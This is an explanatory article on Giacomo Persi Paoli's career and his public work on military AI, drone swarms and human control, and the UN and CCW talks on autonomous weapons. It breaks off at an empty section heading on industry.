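# Giacomo Persi Paoli's interviews, talks and op-eds on AI and international security

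## Who Persi Paoli is and where he has spoken

Giacomo Persi Paoli is a researcher on technology and international security and a former Italian naval officer. Until August 2026 he led the Security and Technology Programme at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva. His public statements on AI address whether people can keep control of weapons that find their own targets, whether multilateral diplomacy can keep up with the technology, and what the companies that build AI should do about its military uses.

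Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces. It includes software that schedules spare parts, sorts intelligence reports or suggests targets to an officer, and much of it has nothing to do with firing a weapon. Autonomous weapons, a narrower and more disputed category, select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Readers may therefore learn very little about Persi Paoli's view of autonomous weapons from his remarks about military AI in general.

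States discuss both in multilateral talks, which are open to many states and usually follow UN rules. These talks may aim at a treaty, but they can also produce something more modest, such as a confidence-building measure. Such measures lower the risk of states misreading one another, for example by sharing information or opening a hotline between capitals.

### Career

Persi Paoli started in arms control with small arms. He spent 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy, according to UNIDIR's biographical page *Giacomo Persi Paoli*, and began his research career before he left the service. In 2011 he was a visiting research fellow at the Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) in Ottawa. Its profile describes him as a naval officer and doctoral candidate who was also a consultant for the Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva. By then he had already worked at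 UNIDIR once, as lead researcher on "post-manufacture marking", which means putting identifying marks on firearms after they leave the factory so that investigators can trace them. Marking doesn't ban any weapons, and governments only have to follow a procedure. This work is not enough to infer his views on AI from, but it gave him practical experience of disarmament well before he worked on algorithms.

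He then moved to RAND Europe, a policy research organisation that works largely for public bodies, where he rose to Associate Director. He ran its portfolio on science, technology and innovation in defence and security, and directed its Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies. Foresight researchers write several plausible futures and test a decision against each of them. *Dr Giacomo Persi Paoli*, a profile from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists the UN, NATO, the European Defence Agency, the British Ministry of Defence and the Australian Navy among the clients whose projects he worked on. Several of these buy or operate military technology, so he knew its users before he began to advise diplomats on limiting it.

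He has a doctorate in economics from the University of Rome and master's degrees in political science and international affairs. None of these degrees is in computer science or law. He speaks about AI as an analyst of its effects on security, and he has some experience of military operations.

When he returned to UNIDIR, he took charge of the Security and Technology Programme, which covers cyber security, AI, autonomous weapons and uncrewed systems. Many biographies still give this as his present post, but they are out of date. UNIDIR's staff page *Our people* listed him as head in mid-August 2026. By 29 August, UNIDIR's programme page *Security and Technology* listed him as a Fellow and named Francesca Bosco, a specialist in cyber security and digital resilience, as Acting Head. The page gives no reason for the change. UNIDIR's *Global Knowledge Network* describes Fellows as experts whose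 work adds new perspectives to the institute's research, some of whom hold university posts elsewhere.

He has also held two advisory roles outside the institute. He is one of the experts who advise the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international panel connected with the REAIM summits, which governments have held outside the UN since 2023 to discuss responsible military AI. Think7's *Task Force 1* also lists him as one of four co-chairs of a group on AI and quantum technology, under a chair from the Canadian institute CIGI. Think7 is a network of think tanks that prepares proposals for the G7 governments. Both bodies work by committee, so their recommendations are poor evidence of what he would have written alone.

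### What UNIDIR is

UNIDIR belongs to the UN but sets its own research programme. The UN Secretary-General appoints its director, who reports to the General Assembly, and a Board of Trustees reviews the institute's work. Robin Geiss, an international lawyer, has been director since April 2021. UNIDIR's report on its 2025 activities, *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), went to the Assembly with the Board's endorsement.

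Voluntary contributions, mainly from governments, pay for most of this work, and the UN's regular budget adds a small subsidy. Companies also contribute. Microsoft, for example, co-sponsored the institute's June 2026 AI conference, according to an advance announcement (UNIDIR, 2026). The institute therefore has to keep its donors willing to give from year to year.

UNIDIR advises states, while national delegations do the negotiating. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, for example, says in *Ambassador Tomaso Pietro Marchegiani, Italy's New Permanent Representative* (2026) that it follows and coordinates negotiations on several kinds of weapon, including lethal autonomous weapons. UNIDIR has no vote in such talks, and delegations may take up its ideas or ignore them. Its researchers write studies, bring officials together with engineers and lawyers,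 and train diplomats who are new to a subject. So when Persi Paoli describes what governments ought to do, he is giving advice that commits neither the UN nor any state.

Since June 2026 UNIDIR has gathered its work on AI under a new Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Its page on the centre lists command and control, autonomous weapons, human-machine interfaces and compliance with international law under AI in the military domain. Persi Paoli helped present the centre to the public, but by November 2026 the page listed Bosco as a team member and not him.

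### Where he has spoken

The earliest item in the table below is a 2022 podcast episode, Lethal Autonomous Weapons' *Will Military Swarms Be the Next Weapon of Mass Destruction?* Paola Gaeta and Marta Bo interviewed him about military robot swarms for a research project on autonomous weapons and war crimes at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. The episode's notes refer listeners to a 2020 study of swarms that he wrote with Merel Ekelhof for UNIDIR.

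Most of the later entries are conferences, and two of these were not mainly about AI. UNIDIR's *Quantum technologies and their implications for international peace and security* (2024) covered computing, communication and other uses of quantum physics. Its *Neurotechnologies and their implications for international peace and security* (2025) covered devices that connect to the brain or nervous system. Both programmes list him as moderating the session on governance and then closing the day. He also spoke on a panel at the quantum conference, so the lack of a record of that session matters more than it does for the sessions he moderated.

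Three other events were closer to AI or digital security. In February 2025 he moderated a panel at the "Military Talks", which the French defence ministry organised alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) described the event afterwards. The programme for UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025) lists him as moderator of a lunch panel on the Global Commission's work. Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW) listed him as a speaker, but its profile, *Dr Giacomo Persi Paoli*, does not give a session or date.

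His own words on AI are available in writing from two occasions. HCSS (2024) included a short statement from him in its list of the Global Commission's experts. UNIDIR published a longer interview with him, *A new home for AI governance* (2026), on the day it launched its AI centre. The programme for a briefing on the centre that morning (UNIDIR, 2026) also lists him for seven minutes of welcome and introductions.

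| Date | Event | Subject | His role | Do his words survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons podcast, episode 10 | Military robot swarms | Interviewee | As audio, with a short written summary |
| 22 November 2024 | UNIDIR conference, Geneva | Quantum technology and security | Speaker, moderator, closing remarks | No text |
| December 2024 | HCSS list of Global Commission experts | Norms for military AI | Author of a statement | Yes, two sentences |
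| 10 February 2025 | Military Talks, Paris, as HCSS reported | Development of military AI | Moderator | No text |
| 2025 | UNIDIR conference on AI | Work of the Global Commission | Moderator | No text |
| 24 November 2025 | UNIDIR conference, Geneva | Neurotechnology and security | Moderator, closing remarks | No text |
| 17 June 2026 | UNIDIR briefing, Geneva | The new AI centre | Welcome | No text |
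| 17 June 2026 | UNIDIR interview | The new AI centre | Interviewee | Yes, three answers |
| Undated | SICW, Singapore | Not stated | Speaker | No text |

The organisers' pages do not include the text of what he said on the panels, in the closing remarks, in the welcome or in Singapore. Most of these pages are programmes or speaker lists, so they show only what the organisers planned.

### How much weight the record can bear

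In the Global Commission's list of statements, Persi Paoli says that AI could radically transform defence. To gain the benefits and reduce the risks, he says, it is "fundamental to establish global norms of responsible behavior" in how armed forces develop, integrate and use it. He thus accepts that military AI will exist and may do some good, and he wants common standards for it. In UN diplomacy a norm is often an expectation that states accept without a binding treaty, but his two-sentence statement doesn't make clear whether he would also welcome a treaty. In the same document, HCSS prints an identical declaration of pacifism under the names of three other experts, which looks like a copying error. Persi Paoli's statement is probably attributed correctly, because it appears only once and is consistent with his work.

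The June 2026 interview is stronger evidence, with two reservations. First, he gave only three of the seven answers. Geiss gave the other four, including the one about regulation struggling to keep pace with AI, so any quotation from the page needs the right initials beside it. Second, the institute was interviewing its own director and head of programme about a centre it had just opened, a setting in which staff explain their employer's plans. His answers are therefore good evidence of what he was willing to defend in public, but weaker evidence of what he would put first if he were writing for himself.

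Moderating a panel is even weaker evidence of Persi Paoli's views. It shows that the organisers trusted him with the subject, but little more. They may have chosen the questions, and a good moderator will often press an objection he does not share to get a better answer. HCSS's account of the Paris panel he moderated gives the views of one panellist, its analyst Sofia Romansky, at some length. She argued that geopolitical rivalry influences decisions on AI, that agreed principles now need to be put into practice, and that the idea of responsibility could anchor that effort. Her second point sounds much like UNIDIR's own programme, but nothing in the account supports attributing it to Persi Paoli. His presence also does not show that he endorsed the summit's declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, which 26 mainly European states signed.

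His position at the UN may also have shaped what he left out. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and the staff regulations require them to avoid public statements that could cast doubt on their impartiality. UNIDIR also needs rival governments to attend its meetings and relies on governments for most of its money. An official in that position may find it hard to say publicly that a particular country is obstructing talks or has used a weapon recklessly, even if he believes it. If Persi Paoli does not criticise a state, that does not mean he approves of what it does.

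The restraint applies more to naming countries than to speaking plainly about weapons. Geiss, who works under the same constraints, asks on the page of the institute's AI centre, "are we going to let machines target and kill humans?" Persi Paoli could presumably have been as blunt about the technology, so his more measured tone about it may well be his own choice. As a Fellow he may now be freer to discuss particular governments, but every dated statement in the table comes from his time as head of the programme.

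## Drone swarms and human control

Persi Paoli's most detailed public work on weapons is about drone swarms, groups of robots that coordinate to pursue a shared goal. He discussed them in a podcast interview with Gaeta and Bo, which Lethal Autonomous Weapons announced in March 2022. A directory entry for Lethal Autonomous Weapons dates the 34-minute recording to December 2021. The written summary does not include his answer to the question in the title, whether swarms will be the next weapon of mass destruction. Interviewers usually choose such titles, so the wording is not evidence that he ranks swarms with nuclear or chemical weapons.

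The study behind the interview, *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), is the best written guide to his thinking. It examines how people can direct a swarm and the limits of that control. He wrote it with Merel Ekelhof, a lawyer with a NATO certificate in targeting who was then UNIDIR's lead researcher on AI and autonomy, and the findings are equally hers. No armed force was operating a swarm at the time, so they reviewed the literature, interviewed 21 experts and held a focus group with 15 in Washington. The findings therefore describe the designs and tests of 2019, not combat.

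Persi Paoli contributed one sentence to UNIDIR's press release *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020). He called the right multilateral response to military AI "one of the most polarizing arms control questions of the past decade", but did not say which response he preferred.

### How a swarm works

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define a swarm by coordination and set no minimum size. Two robots could be enough, although some experts want at least 40. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded each one, so the display was not a swarm by their definition.

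Each robot in a swarm repeats the same short cycle. It senses its surroundings, usually with a video camera and a navigation sensor such as GPS. It then exchanges information with other robots by radio, Wi-Fi or infrared, such as which areas it has already searched. Some robots coordinate without sending messages, either by observing their neighbours, as fish do in a school, or by following a shared plan that makes the others' movements predictable. Software on the robot then uses this information to choose the next move, and the robot carries it out.

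The software runs separately on every robot, and the group's behaviour results from many small adjustments. Suppose each drone keeps ten metres from its nearest neighbour and matches its direction. If one drone turns to avoid a tower, its neighbours turn too, then theirs, and soon the whole group has changed course without an order from anyone. With more rules, more robots and an enemy interfering, the result is much harder to foresee. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual rules produce group behaviour, so an engineer can know exactly how each robot works and still not know what a hundred of them will do together.

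### What a person can still decide

Nobody can steer a hundred drones one by one. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones, officials asked for a flight plan for each drone. But the drones worked out their own routes in flight, so the planners had to define a "box" of airspace for the whole group instead. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that human control has to move from the individual robot to the swarm as a whole.

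How much control humans keep depends on how orders reach the robots and how the robots divide the work. The table summarises the main methods in the study. Designers can combine them, for instance by having a leader set the route and using voting to share data.

| Method | How it works | What a person can still decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | One robot receives the order and gives every other robot its task | Fairly detailed tasks, and changes to them | Losing that robot can cripple the swarm, unless another can replace it |
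| Hierarchy | Several "squad leaders" receive the order and pass it down | Tasks for each squad | Orders travel more slowly as the group grows |
| Agreement among robots | Robots allocate tasks through votes or bids | The goal, the limits and the rules for comparing bids | The operator may not know in advance which robot will do what |
| Local rules | Each robot reacts to its neighbours, and a group pattern emerges | The goal, the limits and the design of the rules | Group behaviour is very hard to predict |
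| Library of behaviours | Each robot carries a set of programmed responses | Which programme runs, and when to switch | The library may contain nothing for an unexpected situation |

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also ranked different control designs on resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's influence during a mission. No design ranked best on every criterion. They based the rankings on judgement rather than measurements, but the trade-off they describe is plausible. A swarm with a central controller is more predictable but easier to cripple. A swarm given only a general goal can reassign tasks when it loses robots or radio contact, but its operator has less say in what it does. An armed force that expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to choose a design that gives its officers less control.

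The experts disagreed about how serious this is. Some considered emergent behaviour unpredictable by nature, while others thought people could learn to recognise simple patterns and correct them. Many developers were still uneasy about military use of the most decentralised designs.

### A search for vehicles

An invented case shows where the human decisions fall. A commander sends twelve armed drones to look for enemy armoured vehicles in a valley.

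1. The commander sets the goal. Engineers have already defined in software what counts as an armoured vehicle, and intelligence officers have reported who else may be in the valley.
2. The commander limits the area to a box of four kilometres by five, and the time to forty minutes.
3. The drones divide the box among themselves and tell one another what they have searched. If one crashes, the others cover its share. No person directs this part.
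4. One drone detects a shape that matches the definition, and two others move closer to view it from different angles.
5. In one version of the system, an operator now sees the pictures and approves or rejects the target. The software then picks the drone that will attack, according to distance and payload. In a more autonomous version, the drones attack any match inside the box.
6. An operator with a working radio link can still call off the attack. If the enemy jams the link, only the limits from step 2 and any programmed instruction to break off remain.

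With operator approval, a person still selects the target, even though nobody chooses which drone to use. Without that approval, the last decisions a person is certain to make are the goal, the area and the time limit. If a family drives a tractor into the valley after twenty minutes, their safety depends on the recognition software and on someone noticing them in time.

Diplomats tend to look for human control at the moment of attack. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider this too narrow, because analysts, planners and commanders have all shaped the attack by then. The argument probably owes much to Ekelhof. Their short version, UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020), lists her dissertation on the "distributed conduct of war" among its sources.

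Their description of military practice is convincing, but if ten people each made a small part of the decision, a court may struggle to find one who is guilty of killing the family on the tractor. They conclude that swarms do not inevitably end human control. That is easy to accept where an operator approves each target, but much harder for a swarm that attacks on its own and coordinates through local rules, given what they report about predicting such groups. They also set no minimum level of control and do not say how long people should trust a swarm they cannot interrupt.

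### The comparison with weapons of mass destruction

Scale is the best reason to take the comparison seriously. One expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that a large swarm might need only one operator, whereas keeping a single Predator drone in the air for a day can take up to 168 people. A small group could then launch far more weapons than it could fly by hand, and kill many people. Errors could also multiply, because robots with the same software may all misread the same scene. Burkhalter (2026) reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worry that autonomous weapons may fail to tell a fighter from a wounded soldier.

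Ekelhof and Persi Paoli only briefly mention others' claim that swarms could cause mass casualties or serve as a deterrent in place of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They cite Zachary Kallenborn, who later discussed the idea with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). They also comment on *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film in which tiny armed drones hunt people, noting that it is unclear from the film whether the drones communicate at all. Much of the danger it depicts would thus come from cheap weapons in large numbers, whether or not they coordinate as a swarm.

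Swarms have other uses that weaken the comparison. They can search for survivors, shield a convoy or strike a single radar, and their users can restrict them to a small area, whereas poison gas harms everyone it reaches, whatever its user intended. Mass killing with a swarm may also be harder than it sounds. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that robots able to find targets, communicate and navigate at once can be expensive, and that enemies can jam or hack their links.

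The label therefore suits a large swarm that someone sends against people without approving the targets, but not swarms in general, so a ban on the whole class, like the one on chemical weapons, would fit swarms badly. The ICRC (2026) instead proposes rules about targets, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Those rules would outlaw the swarms in *Slaughterbots* and could still permit the search for armoured vehicles, but not an attack on a civilian lorry that soldiers had borrowed.

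### What the Geneva talks agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The convention has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block one. States discuss other military uses of AI elsewhere in the UN.

Swarms were a marginal topic in these talks when Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote. In 2019 the delegates had agreed that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that weapons comply with international law. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that some governments took this to mean direct control at all times, while others thought it enough for people to design the weapon and set its limits. Governments cannot avoid this disagreement when they discuss swarms, because people cannot directly control every robot in one.

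The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). States agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and confirmed that the laws of war apply to them. They also accepted a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. The report is not a treaty, and the group did not decide whether one should follow.

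Governments interpreted the text differently almost immediately. Türkiye told the expert group, according to another United Nations transcript, that the wording on control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control and saw no need for new prohibitions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted negotiations on a binding protocol.

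The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from that December, defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This appears broad enough to cover a swarm that attacks on its own, but probably not one whose operator approves every target. The draft doesn't settle whether the whole swarm or each drone counts as the weapon, which greatly affects what a person has to control. The chair was still proposing changes to the definition on 31 August, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, so the final wording may differ. The chair listed no separate rules for swarms when he presented the report.

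UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go much further, and in 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. Austria cited a renewed appeal from him and the ICRC's president in September 2026. Persi Paoli took no side on a ban in the swarm study.

States did not conclude the treaty in 2026. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that delegates at the CCW's review conference in November could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026), a supporter of a treaty, describes in the critical account *Russia and the United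 States block legal rules on AI weapons* how Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on the Saturday morning, the delegates had dropped both and settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

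## Whether multilateral talks can keep up with AI

States took twelve years to get from their first discussion of autonomous weapons to the promise of an instrument. In the June 2026 interview about UNIDIR's new AI centre, Persi Paoli pointed to a problem other than the speed of diplomacy. In his view, the people who know most about governing AI seldom meet the people who deal with war, and somebody has to bring them together.

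### The gap he describes

He accepts that there are plenty of AI initiatives, but complains in the UNIDIR interview that "relatively few" of them deal with international peace and security, because many concentrate on innovation, economic growth, digital governance or human rights. One example is the draft on AI governance that a UN committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft was about non-military uses, so targeting software was outside its scope.

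Military uses come up in other meetings, which he calls specialised and fragmented. He and his UNIDIR colleague Yasmin Afina had already described six processes that touch on military AI, four inside the UN and two outside it, in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). One deals only with autonomous weapons and another only with human rights.

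He also says that people outside the security field are developing many of the most advanced practices in testing, accountability and risk management, and that they rarely talk to those inside it. If he is right, armed forces may repeat mistakes that others have already learned to avoid.

The first part of this argument is becoming less true. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that governments put AI on the agendas of many forums in 2025, inside and outside the UN, and that efforts to address its effects on security grew broader and deeper. But more forums can also mean more fragmentation, so the second part is probably stronger now.

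Civilian engineers can teach armed forces how to test AI systems, but their own test results will seldom hold for military use. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a UNIDIR road map published that July, that a system which passes its tests in a desert may perform badly in snow. Enemies will also try to fool it, for instance by slipping false examples into its training data.

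### Who said what about speed

The remark in the UNIDIR interview about rules lagging behind AI was Geiss's. Persi Paoli did not say there that diplomacy is too slow.

Persi Paoli comes closer to the subject in his co-written work, where he and his colleagues call military AI a "fast-evolving issue" and regular dialogue between states urgent. They are more specific about speed in battle, warning that if two rivals use systems that react to each other in microseconds, a crisis could grow before any commander has time to stop it. Some call this scenario a "flash war". They also point out that an AI system's performance may change as it takes in new data. The results of a single test may therefore soon be out of date, so they want repeated evaluations and legal reviews.

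The same text shows how quickly the subject changes. In July 2025 the six authors described AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, as "on the horizon". Eleven months later Persi Paoli listed agentic AI first among the new centre's research topics.

Talks can also fall behind because they stay vague, and holding them more often would not fix that. Afina and Persi Paoli complain that the specifics of why and how to regulate military AI are "consistently missing from the picture".

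### What the centre is supposed to do

UNIDIR describes the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a permanent, global platform. Persi Paoli divided its work into knowledge, dialogue and action. For knowledge, the centre will produce research that officials can use, starting with agentic AI, the risks of proliferation, and the links between fields such as cyber security and biosecurity. For dialogue, it will bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society. For action, it will provide training and practical tools, including guidance for governments writing a national strategy on AI and defence.

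The centre also plans a lexicon of AI security, and Persi Paoli and colleagues show why diplomats might need one. In some countries the armed forces guard borders, fight organised crime and deliver medicines, while in others they do little besides prepare for war. Two delegates can agree on a rule for "military AI" and mean different things by it. A lexicon would expose that misunderstanding, but it would help less with the dispute over human control, because Türkiye and Austria understand each other well enough and want different things.

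In the interview, he gave no dates for these products and no measure outsiders could use to judge whether the centre had succeeded. *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis on the law and security website Just Security, welcomes the centre as a stable forum for discussion but notes that it cannot replace talks between governments, and Persi Paoli did not claim that it could.

### What the road map adds

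The July 2025 road map is more concrete than the interview. Its six authors set out ten steps, seven of them for national governments acting alone. A defence ministry can keep logs of what its AI systems decide, have technical experts investigate accidents, and write into its rules that commanders answer for an AI system as they do for human subordinates. It can also control how it scraps old systems, so that armed groups do not get hold of them. A ministry could start on these steps next year without another country's consent, whatever happens in Geneva, so they may be the authors' best answer to the problem of keeping up with AI.

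Two of the other steps concern regional organisations, such as the African Union, which could write measures to suit local conditions and exchange ideas with other regions. For the remaining and most ambitious step, Persi Paoli and colleagues propose a permanent UN process in which states would discuss military AI as a whole, agree on core principles and later turn them into voluntary norms. To save time, states would begin with wording they have already accepted elsewhere, such as in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

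Their model for the norms is the UN Programme of Action on small arms, the field in which Persi Paoli began his career, and its instrument on tracing. The comparison is weak because investigators can trace a marked rifle, whereas the owner of a piece of software can remove any mark it carries, and someone can copy it without the original going missing. Governments could borrow the political form of the small arms agreement, but they would need another way to check compliance.

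The authors write in their own names, not UNIDIR's, but the Netherlands and South Korea help fund the programme that produced the road map. Both governments also sponsor the UN resolutions on military AI and started the REAIM summits. The call for a UN process is therefore close to the policy of two donors and not entirely disinterested, though that does not make it bad advice.

Think 7's *T7 Canada Communiqué*, from the same year (2025), adds little on military AI. The AI and quantum group that Persi Paoli co-chaired recommended a shared knowledge base on AI markets, a contact group on quantum supply chains, and an observatory to track how well countries are preparing for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. None of these is a confidence-building measure for armed forces. The communiqué does propose a system of autonomy levels for AI-enabled weapons, but that came from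 the peace and security task force, whose listed chairs do not include him. At most, the AI and quantum group shares the road map's preference for exchanging information before writing rules.

### How one confidence-building measure would work

Persi Paoli and colleagues list four measures that states could adopt, describing each in a line or less. States could exchange information, notify one another of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, set up joint groups of technical experts, and report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them.

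Two neighbouring countries with a tense border have agreed to tell each other about exercises with AI-enabled weapons. One plans to fly a swarm of sixty drones for three days, thirty kilometres from the border. Two weeks beforehand, its defence ministry sends the other government a form with four entries.

| What the ministry shares | Misreading it prevents | What goes wrong if the entry is missing or false |
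|---|---|---|
| Dates and area | The drones are gathering for an attack | Drones outside the stated area look like a surprise attack |
| Number of drones, and whether they carry weapons | An unarmed training flight is a strike force | Radar may reveal extra drones, but probably not hidden weapons |
| Whether an operator approves each attack | A sudden turn by the software is an order from a general | The neighbour has almost no way to check |
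| A contact officer and telephone number | An accident was deliberate | An unanswered call confirms the neighbour's worst fear |

On the second day the neighbour's radar picks up a dense group of aircraft heading for the border, and its warning software rates an attack as likely. The officer on duty sees from the form that the group is still inside the announced area, and telephones. Without the form, the officer might have had a few minutes to decide whether to open fire, with only the software's rating as a guide.

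Suppose the first country left twenty drones off the form because they carry a secret sensor. The neighbour was used to unannounced drones before the agreement, but now they look like something the first country wanted to hide, so an incomplete notice may be more dangerous than none. Worse, a government that plans to attack can announce an exercise, move its drones into position and gain several hours while the other side checks the notice.

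The road map does not discuss states that withhold information or misreport. Observers at the exercise could count the drones, but they couldn't see from the ground whether a person approves each target, and engineers could change that with a software update the night before. A fuller inspection would mean showing a rival how the software works, which few armed forces would accept. The road map also allows different definitions of "military", so the first country might declare that its border drones belong to the police and fall outside the agreement. Notification can still help two governments that both fear an accidental war, but it offers little protection against a government that wants one.

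### What states have done so far

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024. The text had passed in committee by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations. States asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments, companies and scientists and to write a report. Afina and Persi Paoli praised the open call but found that some technical experts never heard of such invitations, and that others, especially in poorer countries, lacked the means to reply. It was also unclear how much any contribution influenced the final report. This is good evidence for Persi Paoli's argument about separate communities, since many engineers did not respond even though the UN had invited them.

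Resolution 80/58 followed on 1 December 2025. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and 5 against. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia had both opposed the text in committee the month before. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, with no mandate to negotiate, and, according to UNODA, a factual summary for the committee's next session.

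The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes them as the second stage of the process that began with resolution 79/239. States from across the world attended, along with researchers, companies and campaign groups. The Asser Institute (2026), a centre for international law in The Hague, noted growing attention to decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends actions to commanders. Its researcher Marta Bo, who had interviewed Persi Paoli about swarms, welcomed the wider scope.

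The participants considered everything from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they reached no consensus except that more consultations would be useful. In this case, the charge that diplomacy is slow is hard to rebut, because US forces had already used an AI system called Maven to help find targets in Iran between February and April.

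Most of the states present wanted a new UN process, according to Just Security, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which every member state may join. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that the UN was launching such an initiative. How much any such body can do will depend on its mandate and on whether it decides by majority or by consensus.

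Governments have continued to discuss the subject outside the UN, at the REAIM summits. They issued a call to action in The Hague in 2023 and agreed on a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. Spain planned the third summit for September 2025 but held it in A Coruña in February 2026. Kenya will host the fourth in April 2027. The organisers have attracted companies and engineers more easily than the UN has, so the summits come close to the kind of meeting Persi Paoli wants. But the organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, and in June the Russian delegation called the summits "destructive" and an attempt to impose ready-made solutions.

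### When major powers refuse

The events of June also show the limits of his diagnosis. The United States stayed away because of a political objection, not because its diplomats lacked contact with the right engineers. According to Just Security, it regards a UN role in deciding the future of AI as a violation of national sovereignty, and it had already prevented the UN Disarmament Commission from formally taking up new technologies in 2026. Russia then proposed the same commission as the place to discuss military AI. The commission works by consensus, so Russia could have blocked any result there.

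China voted for resolution 80/58 and supports a new UN process, but as an advanced military power it will probably be wary of rules that would take away an advantage. Better connections between experts can correct misunderstandings, but they can do little to persuade a government that understands a proposal and doesn't want it.

Major powers can disagree even about a principle that sounds uncontroversial. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against. Their votes don't prove that they want AI to make launch decisions. A few months earlier, Persi Paoli and colleagues had noted that several nuclear-armed states say they have no plans to use AI in nuclear decisions. Some governments seem more willing to declare such a limit themselves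 than to accept one from the Assembly.

Supporters of a treaty have another reason to distrust Persi Paoli's approach. States that can point to conferences, lexicons and voluntary norms may feel less pressure to accept binding rules. Voluntary norms can also lose support quickly. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than fifty states endorsed it, but Washington has since suspended its work on the declaration.

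The road map offers the reply that voluntary norms would not prevent states from negotiating binding rules for particular uses, and that a general forum could leave the specialist ones freer to do so. A treaty is also unlikely soon, which supports this reply. Even on autonomous weapons, where talks are furthest along, states have only agreed to draft an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

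This is a good argument for taking smaller steps now, but a poor one for delaying negotiations, since a treaty that takes many years should be started early. Just Security suggests that the United States and Russia might join a new working group if it could act only by consensus, but the autonomous weapons talks produced little under that same rule. A group that decided by majority could move faster, though it might write norms that neither Washington nor Moscow would follow.

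## What he asks of industry

Persi Paoli has said little in public about companies and has made no demands of them. In the June 2026 interview with UNIDIR, he said the institute's engagement would expand, "especially with industry", because developers and deployers play a critical role "in shaping security outcomes". Deployers are organisations that use a system, so the word covers armies as well as firms. He did not name any company or say what companies should do differently.

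Another remark is available only second-hand. In autumn 2025 he spoke at a UN event about the Global Commission's final report, which calls for military AI to be "responsible by design", meaning that developers consider ethics and law from the start. According to the UN account in HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, he said this sends the right message because responsibility is a deliberate choice and cannot be incidental. He then pointed to the many steps that states can take at home.

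He is more specific in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), a policy note for the Commission. The British foreign ministry funded the note, which advises defence ministries to include requirements on transparency, safety and testing in their tenders. Firms must then meet these requirements to win the contract, which is why Persi Paoli and Afina call purchasing rules a form of "soft law". They also suggest prizes and research grants for reliable systems, and certificates modelled on existing military standards for software. His clearest demands on industry therefore reach companies through their customers. This gives a careful ministry power over its suppliers, but it doesn't restrain a ministry that wants fast delivery with little scrutiny.

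### Why decisions inside a firm matter

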